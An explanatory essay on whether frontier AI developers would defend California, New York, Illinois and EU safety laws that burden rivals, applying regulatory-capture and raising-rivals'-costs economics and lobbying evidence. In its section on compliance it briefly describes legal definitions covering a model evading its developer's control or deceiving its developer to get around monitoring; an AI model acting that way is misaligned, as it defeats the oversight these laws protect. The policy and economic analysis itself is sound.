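# Would frontier AI developers defend safety rules that raise their rivals' costs?

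## What is the claim, and which rules does it concern?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require these companies to manage the most severe risks of their models. The three states also require them to publish how they do so and to report serious incidents, and Illinois will make them pay outside auditors. Companies usually resist regulation, and New York's bill lost some of its requirements after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Yet OpenAI has endorsed the state laws, whose definitions and duties are nearly identical, as the foundation of a de facto national standard. The company calls this "reverse federalism", according to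 MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Critics suspect that developers who ask for regulation want to shut out competitors. A barrier to entry is a cost that a new firm must bear before it can compete with established firms, or incumbents. If a safety law works as a barrier to entry, incumbents may gain from it even though they also pay to comply. Critics call this regulatory capture, which means steering regulation toward an industry's interest and away from the public's.

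The same reasoning can also support the hope that companies that have paid to comply, and whose rivals would have to pay too, would defend the rules against repeal. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law, once in force, changes who wants to keep it and how much power they have.

### Three separate claims

Both the charge and the hope depend on claims that people often run together:

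1. Developers support the rules because the rules hurt their rivals.
2. Developers that have already complied will resist repeal.
3. Their resistance will keep the rules in force.

These are claims about motive, conduct and political effect, and each can be true without the others.

Suppose a developer backs a bill because it expects the cost to slow a smaller rival. The bill passes, and the rival copies the safety documents that the leading companies have already published, hires a few people and continues its work. The critics were right about the motive, but the developer now gains nothing from the law and has no reason to defend it. The same is true if the law doesn't apply to the rival. California lawmakers wrote in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and all three state laws put their heaviest duties only on developers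 with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A developer may also resist repeal for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Its managers may think the rules are right, or fear that whatever replaces them will be worse. The money already spent on compliance is not by itself a reason to resist, because it is a sunk cost that repeal would not return. Repeal would save the company the yearly expense of reports and audits, so a developer that cared only about its own costs would welcome it. A developer could also be indifferent. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of the companies building frontier models to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate. A company that does this saves little when one state repeals its law, so it has little reason to fight for or against repeal.

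Developers might also defend the rules and lose. The main threat to the state laws in 2026 has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House proposal. A Senate draft described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also override state AI laws, while letting the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. Congress could pass either one even if every developer objected. It could also leave the state laws alone because of deadlock, or because voters worry about AI. If a law is still in force a year after companies defended it, that alone does not show that they saved it.

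What would count as keeping the rules in force is also unclear. California lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Congress could go further and replace all three state laws with a federal statute that imposes the same duties or weaker ones. A company that lobbied for the weaker statute could truthfully say it supports AI safety regulation, so judging its conduct requires knowing which duties it defended and against what alternative.

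Of the three claims, the one about conduct is the easiest to check, because companies testify, lobby and donate when a repeal is under discussion, and much of this is on the public record. The claim about motive is harder to check, because a developer that believes in a rule and a developer that wants to burden its rivals will sign the same letter of support. Checking the claim about effect requires judging what legislators would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

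### What compliance consists of

"Compliance machinery" here means the documents, procedures and people that a developer needs to obey these laws. Much of it is older than the laws. The legislatures of California and New York both found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but justified legislation on the ground that some developers disclosed too little or did so inconsistently. So the laws did not cause all of the machinery's cost, and a leading developer would probably keep part of it after a repeal.

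The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the protection of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

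California lets each developer set its own thresholds for how much risk is too much, and the state can then fine a developer that breaks its own framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the Washington think tank AEI, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A weakness of letting developers set their own thresholds is that a cautious developer takes on stricter obligations than a careless one.

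Before releasing a model, a developer's staff check whether it has crossed one of the framework's thresholds and whether the safeguards work. The framework must explain how the results affect the decision to release it. Some developers also commission an independent evaluation, in which outsiders test for risks that the model itself poses. The state laws require large developers to describe their approach to these evaluations and to disclose how far outsiders took part, but do not require them to hire outside evaluators.

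Developers must publish a "transparency report" with each new model. The largest developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the results, along with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. A system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a model, meets the requirement. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default.

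Incident reporting needs people who watch for trouble and someone with the authority to decide what counts as an incident. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only such deception can qualify before anyone has suffered harm, so mandatory reports should be rare.

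Whistleblower channels let a company's safety staff report concerns. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel.

In a compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, which is separate from testing the model. The developer's employees test models, write the reports and answer regulators. They and the auditors have the most direct personal stake in the rules because they could lose work if the rules were repealed, whereas a published framework can stay on a website at almost no expense. If policy feedback operates inside these companies, it may well begin with them.

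### The four laws

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Status | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration already open | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
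| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later followed its pattern. The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one above the revenue threshold. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and be honest in their statements about catastrophic risk. They must also tell their safety staff about the right to report dangers and violations, and may not silence or retaliate against those who use it. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework,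 follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments, which bring the act into line with California's, on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), contains no audit duty or whistleblower section.

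New York has gone further than California in building a regulator. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A private company's statement must name every owner of 5 percent or more. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law, the RAISE Act, and may add reporting requirements by regulation, so developers' duties could grow without new legislation. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported the opening of registration on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

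Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its annual audit requirement, which neither California nor New York has. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explaining each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and forbids making the fee depend on the result. It also gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer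 may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Because the audit assesses compliance, a developer could pass by faithfully following a lax framework.

The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI, but its rules for general-purpose models are the ones that concern frontier developers. Every provider of such a model must document certain information about it. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate its "systemic risks". Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice for doing so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks beyond those in the American laws, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

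The Commission also has stronger powers than the states. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its AI Office quickly used the first of these powers, making its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A 2026 amendment postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. When that delay was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it did not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

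If Congress overrode all three state laws, the European rules would still require a developer that sells in Europe to assess and mitigate the risks of its most advanced models. The developer would not have to make filings in New York and Illinois, meet the 72-hour deadlines or face the Illinois audit, which no developer has yet had to undergo.

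## How can a rule that costs a company money leave it better off?

When a rule costs a company less than it costs its competitors, or keeps some of them out of the market, the company can sell more or charge a higher price. The extra income may exceed what the company spends to comply.

Whether a rule can leave a company better off depends largely on the kind of cost it imposes. A per-unit compliance cost, such as a paid safety check on every customer request, grows with sales. A fixed compliance cost does not grow with sales. For example, writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Economists have modeled the two kinds of cost separately and reached different conclusions about which companies would support a rule.

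### Where the idea comes from

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, whereas economists had often explained it as an attempt to protect the public. An industry may want subsidies, price-fixing or measures against substitute products, but he expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of rivals. His example was the quota system for imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler explained that refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new company that started refining oil.

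Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. Stigler also did not think that industries get everything they want. Small firms have more influence in politics than their sales would give them in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A legislature that favours small firms may also exempt them from a costly rule, and the large firms then lose the advantage they hoped for.

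Stigler wrote mostly about what an industry wants as a whole, but firms in the same industry often disagree. Oster's *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups* (1982) looks at groups of firms within an industry, some of which may see a rule as an advantage over the others.

A year later the same idea appeared in antitrust economics, the study of how firms unfairly exclude competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways of hurting a competitor. A firm that cuts its prices to drive a rival out loses money at first and may never recover it. Raising the rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less. They also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

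Bruce Yandle's article on "bootleggers and Baptists", also from 1983, helps explain how such rules find political support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers can quietly help the politicians who do. The two groups don't have to cooperate. In AI policy, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and a developer that wants to hold back its rivals would be a bootlegger. A developer can also be both, if its managers believe in a rule that also helps the company.

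Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, observed that a regulation can raise consumer welfare and some producers' profits at the same time. It is therefore hard to infer a company's motive for supporting a rule from the benefit it receives. They proposed a test for whether supporters wanted a rule in order to profit by raising rivals' costs. If the rule could not plausibly both raise those costs and bring its supporters a profit, one can reject that explanation, but passing the test does not confirm it.

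### When raising rivals' costs pays

Salop and Scheffman consider a market with one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the customers the fringe doesn't. When a rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less, and the dominant firm can sell its usual quantity at a higher price. The rule may raise the dominant firm's costs too. According to *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), the dominant firm is still certain to gain if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

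The price rise depends on the fringe's marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. Written out, the condition is:

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)]

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, η, is the percentage by which the fringe expands its output after the same rise.

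Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 2. The term in square brackets is then 1.5. A rule that adds $3 to the fringe's marginal cost lets the dominant firm raise its price by $2, so the firm gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost. The price would rise by less if customers were more willing to stop buying. If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the dominant firm could not gain from raising its rivals' costs.

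The condition compares the dominant firm's average cost, which includes its fixed compliance costs, with the fringe's marginal cost, which does not. A competitor that pays a large audit fee and stays in business has no reason to charge more afterwards, because the fee is the same however much it sells. A fixed cost can therefore help the dominant firm only by changing which firms are in the market. As Salop and colleagues note, a company deciding whether to enter looks at its average cost, so fixed costs affect that decision.

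### Costs that grow with sales

In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) tries to explain why some companies lobby for climate regulation. In her basic model, two firms sell the same product. A policymaker decides how strict to make a rule, and the firms offer political contributions to influence the decision. Then each firm chooses how much to produce. A stricter rule raises both firms' per-unit costs, but it raises one firm's more, for example because its machinery is older.

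Let demand be P = A − Q, where P is the price, Q is the total quantity sold and A is a constant. If the firms have no other costs, a firm with a per-unit compliance cost of c, facing a rival with a cost of k, earns a profit of:

(A − 2c + k)² ÷ 9

The firm's own cost counts twice in this formula and its rival's cost counts once, so the firm gains from the rule only if its rival's per-unit compliance cost is more than twice its own. The table shows the results when A is 12.

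| Case | Own cost per unit | Rival's cost per unit | Price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Rival's cost is three times as high | 1 | 3 | 5.3 | 18.8 | 5.4 |
| Rival's cost is one and a half times as high | 1 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 11.1 |

When the rule adds 3 to the rival's costs and 1 to the firm's, the price rises by 1.3, which more than covers the firm's extra cost, and the firm also sells more. When the rule adds only 1.5 to the rival's costs, the price rises by 0.8, which doesn't cover the firm's extra cost of 1. The firm would then be better off without the rule, even though complying costs it less than it costs its rival.

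Salop and colleagues analyse regulation as an auction in which the firms that want a rule must pay as much as it costs the firms that lose from it. The rule in the table would fail in such an auction, because even in the favourable case the rival loses 10.6 while the firm gains 2.8. In Kennard's model, a policymaker who places too little value on regulation adopts none, whatever the low-cost firm offers. Company support can make a rule stricter when the government already wants one, but it cannot bring about a rule the government does not value.

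The requirement gets easier to meet as the number of firms grows. With N firms, the rule must raise rivals' per-unit costs by an average of more than N ÷ (N − 1) times as much as it raises the firm's own, which is 1.25 times with five firms. The requirement is harder to meet when the rule doesn't cover every rival, as Kennard works out for foreign producers, because the uncovered firms pick up some of the sales that covered rivals lose. If the rule covers only three of five firms, the average increase for the other two covered firms must be more than 2.5 times the firm's own.

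Making compliance cheaper for the high-cost firm can lead to a weaker rule. The high-cost firm objects less, but the low-cost firm has less to gain from the rule and lobbies less for it, and the second effect can be larger. A government that subsidises struggling companies may therefore lose their competitors' support for the rule.

The other result concerns a newcomer deciding whether to compete with the two firms. As the rule becomes stricter, the newcomer's expected profit falls until entry is no longer profitable. At that point, even the incumbent with the higher compliance cost prefers the rule to a slightly weaker one that would let the newcomer in, because both incumbents avoid another competitor. A stricter rule discourages entry in this model only if the newcomer expects its per-unit cost to exceed two-thirds of the incumbents' average.

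### Costs that are the same for every firm

Most of the early theory concerned costs that vary with output, according to *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak). Many of the duties in the AI laws, such as writing a framework or hiring an auditor, look more like fixed costs. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) shows how a fixed cost can benefit some firms even if every firm pays the same amount.

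The model has many firms, each selling its own version of a product. Some firms are more productive than others, so they charge less and sell more. Every firm must pay a fixed cost to be in the market, and the weakest firm only just breaks even. When a rule raises the fixed cost, the weakest firms can no longer cover it and leave. Customers still spend the same total amount, so the remaining firms divide the sales of those that left, and firms that already sell more gain more.

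Suppose a rule adds $1 million a year to each firm's fixed costs, and the departure of other firms raises every survivor's sales by 1 percent. A firm that was earning $500 million before fixed costs gains $5 million and pays $1 million. A firm that was earning $50 million gains $500,000 and pays the same $1 million. Both survive, but only the larger one is better off. If the added fixed cost is the same for every firm, the formula in Macedoni and Weinberger's first proposition implies that firms with above-average sales gain and the other survivors lose.

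Bank regulation after the financial crisis may have worked somewhat like this. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer. Their high financial and administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), which discusses the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler's ideas.

In the model, support should be strongest among large firms in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales, and in industries where fixed costs are already high, because large firms have more to gain there. Frontier AI has both features. But size alone doesn't determine support. In an extension of the model, firms that have to spend unusually large fixed sums to operate under the rule oppose making it stricter.

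Macedoni and Weinberger predict that no firm will lobby for a rule that raises only per-unit costs. This is consistent with Kennard, whose model describes a different kind of rule. Macedoni and Weinberger assume that the rule raises every firm's unit cost by the same percentage. All firms then raise their prices by that percentage, so relative prices stay the same and customers divide their spending as before. Profits do not change, so no firm has a reason to ask for the rule.

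In Kennard's model, the rule raises one firm's unit cost by more than the other's, and customers move to the firm with the smaller increase. If the rule added 1 to both firms' unit costs in the earlier example, each would earn 13.4 instead of 16, and both would oppose it. In both models, no firm supports a rule that raises every firm's unit cost equally. A company that favours a per-unit rule for competitive reasons must be able to comply more cheaply than its rivals, but a large company can gain from a fixed cost even when its rivals can comply just as cheaply.

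### Opposing a rule and later defending it

These models compare a market with a rule to one without it. They do not cover whether having already paid to comply changes how a company views the rule, but a small example can show how it might.

Demand is again P = 12 − Q. Two incumbents are in the market, and a third company would like to enter. The newcomer has a fixed cost of 6 a period, and the incumbents have none. Before fixed costs, each firm earns 16 a period if there are two firms and 9 if there are three. Without a rule, the newcomer enters, because the 9 it would earn is more than its fixed cost of 6.

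The government now proposes a rule that costs each company 20 to prepare for and 1 a period to follow, and the market will last for two periods. The newcomer would have made a total profit of 6, but complying would cost it 22, so it stays out. Each incumbent would earn 16 a period and pay 22 in total, which leaves 10. Without the rule it would earn 9 a period, or 18 in total, so it opposes the rule.

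Suppose the government adopts the rule anyway, and a repeal comes up for a vote after the first period. The incumbent has already spent the 20. If the rule stays, the incumbent will earn 16 in the second period and pay 1, leaving 15. If the legislature repeals it, the newcomer will enter and the incumbent will earn 9, so the incumbent now defends the rule it opposed.

The 20 the incumbent has already spent is a sunk cost, so it does not appear in either of the last two figures. The incumbent still defends the rule, even if it cares only about future profit, because the newcomer would have to spend its own 20 if the rule stayed.

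The reversal happens at any preparation cost between 12 and 30. If the cost were between 4 and 12, the incumbents would support the rule from the beginning. Below 4, the newcomer would comply and enter anyway, so the incumbents would gain nothing from the rule and would oppose it. Above 30, the incumbents would lose money by complying. The balance of political strength also changes, because all three companies stood to lose from the rule when the government first proposed it. By the time of the repeal vote, each incumbent would lose 6 from repeal and the newcomer would gain only 3, so the incumbents could outspend it. Customers would also gain from repeal, since the price would fall from 4 to 3. Whether the rule is worth the higher price to the public depends on how much it improves safety.

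The result reverses if the rule exempts the newcomer. The newcomer is then in the market either way, and the incumbent earns 8 with the rule and 9 without it. The incumbent prefers repeal even though it has already paid to prepare. This case matters for the state AI laws, which exempt smaller developers from their heaviest duties.

### Investing first and lobbying afterwards

In the example, the law forces the incumbent to spend the money. A company might also spend it voluntarily and then ask for a law. Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, modeled this sequence, partly to explain why the chemical company DuPont came to support a ban on its own ozone-depleting products.

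The model has two identical polluting firms. First, each decides whether to pay for a clean technology. Next, the government sets a pollution tax, which the firms try to influence by offering donations. Finally, the firms produce and sell. A clean firm pays no tax, so a high tax benefits that firm by raising the market price and moving customers towards it. Each firm knows this when it decides whether to invest.

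If the government ignores donations, it sets the tax equal to the harm that pollution does. Suppose instead that it gives donations a quarter of the weight it gives to social welfare, and that customers buy the same total quantity whatever the price. If only one of the two firms has adopted the clean technology, the tax is then a third higher than the harm. For some investment costs, only this higher tax makes the clean technology worth buying. Investing gives the firm a reason to lobby for a stricter rule, and it invests because it expects that lobbying to succeed. This can happen even if neither firm has a head start.

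Grey's clean firm is in a stronger political position than the low-cost firm in the table above. It gains more from a higher tax than its rival loses, so it can outbid the rival. Its gain is larger partly because it pays none of the tax, and partly because demand hardly responds to price in the main version of the model. When customers respond more strongly to higher prices, the whole market shrinks and the clean firm gains less.

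Grey also finds that society benefits when the prospect of lobbying persuades a firm to invest in cutting its pollution, at least when demand responds little to price. The drop in pollution outweighs the investment and the market distortion combined. A company that supports a rule in order to take customers from a rival can therefore still leave the public better off.

Polluting industries nevertheless often oppose regulation as a group, and Grey suggests three reasons. Firms lobby largely through trade associations, which depend on consensus and may discourage a member from supporting regulation that the others oppose. A later government may cancel the tax, which makes the early investment risky. And the firms that would gain may be small or new, with little money for lobbying and few political contacts.

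Leading AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any state required them, which matches the order of events in Grey's model. But a developer could also have written its framework early because it was worried about its AI systems or because its customers asked for one. Grey's model fits only if the developer expected its early work to give it an advantage under a future law.

### What the rivals have to do

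For a company to gain from a rule in Macedoni and Weinberger's model or in the entry example, some of its rivals must leave the market or stay out of it. In the models of Kennard and Grey, they only have to sell less. If a rival pays the compliance cost and keeps its customers, the company has its own compliance cost and no gain to offset it. This could easily happen in an industry where investors tolerate years of losses, because a new company may accept a cost that wipes out its current profit if it expects much larger profits later. If the newcomer in the example did this, the incumbent would earn 8 with the rule and 9 without it, just as if the newcomer were exempt.

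The rivals must also fail to catch up. Kennard considers what happens if both firms can invest in lowering their compliance costs before the policymaker decides. If investment is equally cheap for both, they end up with the same costs and neither supports the rule. If it is cheaper for one of them, a gap remains, though it may be too small to make the rule profitable for anyone. Similarly, when clean technology is cheap in Grey's model, both firms buy it, the tax no longer affects either of them, and neither lobbies for the tax. In the entry example, the newcomer will enter in the second period despite the rule if it can prepare and comply for less than 3 in total. Published safety frameworks that it can copy would help it do so.

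Finally, repeal must let the rivals back in. Kennard's model and Macedoni and Weinberger's both assume this, because they compare two states of a market and leave out the time it takes to move between them. But a company that gave up may have lost its staff and investors. If the newcomer in the example will not return after a repeal, the incumbent earns 15 with the rule and 16 without it, so it favours repeal. The incumbent has a competitive reason to defend the rule only while there are companies that would enter without it.

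## Have large firms really backed stricter rules?

Some large companies have backed stricter rules, and American lobbying records suggest that large companies do so more often than small ones. The records are much less informative about motive, and they do not show that large companies usually favour regulation.

### What companies write in their lobbying reports

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report which subjects they lobbied on. They don't have to reveal which side they took, but some do. Macedoni and Weinberger used these reports to test their model, which predicts that large firms can gain from a fixed compliance cost. They read a sample of reports, marked each as supporting stricter regulation, opposing it or unclear, and trained an algorithm on the sample to classify the rest.

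A search for words such as "support" would not have been enough, because one company reported supporting a congressional resolution meant to overturn an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases. The algorithm classified 86 to 87 percent of reports correctly.

Across more than 20,000 reports, a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. Measuring size by employment or market share gives the same pattern. As the model predicts, the link is strongest in concentrated industries, such as beverages, tobacco and clothing manufacture, and in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys.

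Macedoni and Weinberger also tested three other reasons why a large firm might support regulation: to influence the details of a rule, to advertise the quality of its products, or to improve its reputation. They used lobbying expenditure, research spending and ratings of social responsibility as proxies for these motives. Each proxy was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but the link between firm size and support remained after the economists accounted for them. The proxies are rough, because lobbying expenditure, for example, does not measure whether a company got a clause rewritten in its own favour.

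Companies with a lot of physical capital and debt tend to oppose regulation, especially if their equipment is hard to repurpose. A chemical company may have to rebuild a plant to meet a new standard, whereas a company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply. Frontier developers own valuable software but also depend on billions of dollars' worth of computing hardware. They can comply with the state AI laws without replacing that hardware, because the laws mostly require documents and procedures.

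The evidence that larger firms are more likely to support stricter rules is stronger than the evidence on how much more likely they are. In the September 2024 version of the paper, Macedoni and Weinberger found a much weaker link. Their preferred estimates imply that a company with a hundred times the sales of another was less than one percentage point more likely to support stricter rules. Those estimates did not hold capital constant, which may explain part of the difference. The way that version classified reports may explain more of it. It labelled about 97 percent of the reports with a clear position as supportive, compared with about four in five in the sample the economists read themselves. The 2026 version uses large language models for the classification, according to its abstract.

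The 2024 version's "support" category includes both companies that asked for stricter rules and companies that opposed weakening existing ones, so it can't show whether large firms are more likely to do one than the other. The study also covers intellectual property and trade remedies, such as duties on underpriced imports. A company that asks for stronger patents or import duties wants protection for itself, which is different from volunteering for a safety inspection. The companies are all publicly traded and had average yearly sales of $19 billion, so the study does not cover start-ups.

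Most reports don't reveal the company's position, and companies may be more willing to put support in writing than opposition. Macedoni and Weinberger found that the oil company ExxonMobil favoured more restrictive regulation in every case where they could determine its position. That may reflect what ExxonMobil chose to disclose more than its lobbying as a whole. Even a perfect record of positions would not show why companies took them.

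### Companies whose rivals face higher costs

A more direct test is whether companies support a rule when it would be expensive for their rivals. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard studied the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed the bill, but it stalled in the Senate.

Kennard counted a company as a supporter only if it disclosed lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. She estimated the bill's cost to a company's rivals from how many of them were in areas that had coal reserves or relied heavily on coal for electricity. When rivals' expected costs were one standard deviation above the average, a company was about 70 percent more likely to support the bill. The company's own estimated costs, also based on its location, made no clear difference to its support.

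The 70 percent increase is small in absolute terms. About 8 in 1,000 companies in Kennard's data met her definition of a supporter, and the increase would raise that to about 14. Kennard describes the estimates as "purely correlational". Companies with rivals in coal regions may differ from other companies in ways that her data don't capture.

Two aluminium producers illustrate the argument. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that supplied nearly 70 percent of its smelting, and was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Noranda's only smelter bought its electricity from a utility that relied almost entirely on coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

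But Alcoa also helped to found the business coalition whose draft became the model for the bill, and the final version contained special provisions for industries, such as aluminium, that used a lot of energy and faced foreign competition. Among companies in these industries, Kennard found little association between rivals' costs and support for the bill, although the difference from other companies was not statistically significant. Alcoa may have supported the bill both for what it offered aluminium producers and because it would have raised Noranda's costs.

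The electricity company Xcel Energy and other local utilities opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. Xcel discovered only after the vote that the requirement was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, whose old natural gas plants had been able to undercut it because they were already paid for. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

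### What costly rules do to small firms

A company can gain from a rule only if the rule weakens its competitors. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, tested whether American regulation has weakened competitors. US agencies must estimate what their major rules will cost and which industries will pay. Singla used machine learning to extract these estimates from federal documents for 1970 to 2018, then compared small and large establishments in the same state, industry and year. The data cover social regulation, such as environmental and workplace safety rules.

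The table shows the estimated changes when regulatory costs double.

| | Small establishments | Large establishments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of establishments | −1.4% | +1.2% |
| Employees | −1.5% | +1.4% |
| Wages | −1.6% | +1.9% |

In a finer breakdown by size, higher regulatory costs hurt establishments with fewer than 100 employees, helped those with more than 1,000, and had no clear effect on those in between. Among publicly traded companies, the profit rates of the largest tenth rose by 1.2 percentage points when regulatory costs doubled. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on industry concentration, which makes it less likely that some other change in the regulated industries caused these effects.

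Agencies have tried to protect small firms, and Singla's data suggest that it matters whether they succeed. Until the early 2000s, regulation cost small firms less per employee than large ones. Afterwards it cost them considerably more. Regulation was associated with less entry by new firms only after the late 1990s. Gutierrez Gallardo and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, also found that regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

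Mid-sized firms can bear the highest compliance costs per employee. Researchers writing in Fortune (2024) measured how much of employees' paid time went to regulatory compliance. Companies with around 500 employees spent about 47 percent more per employee than small firms and 18 percent more than large ones. One reason is that some rules exempt small businesses. A company that has just outgrown an exemption has to set up the same compliance work as a much larger one, with less revenue to pay for it.

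The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows how a rule can affect newcomers in a software market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the law also kept out apps that people would have used. They estimate that users would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run, not counting any value they place on privacy.

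Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already developed. These answers support the view that the GDPR caused at least part of the decline. The size of its effect is harder to establish because the law applies to any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever it is based, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. The GDPR also limits how companies can use data for advertising, so it reduced revenue as well as raising costs. The frontier AI laws do not restrict a developer's main source of income in this way.

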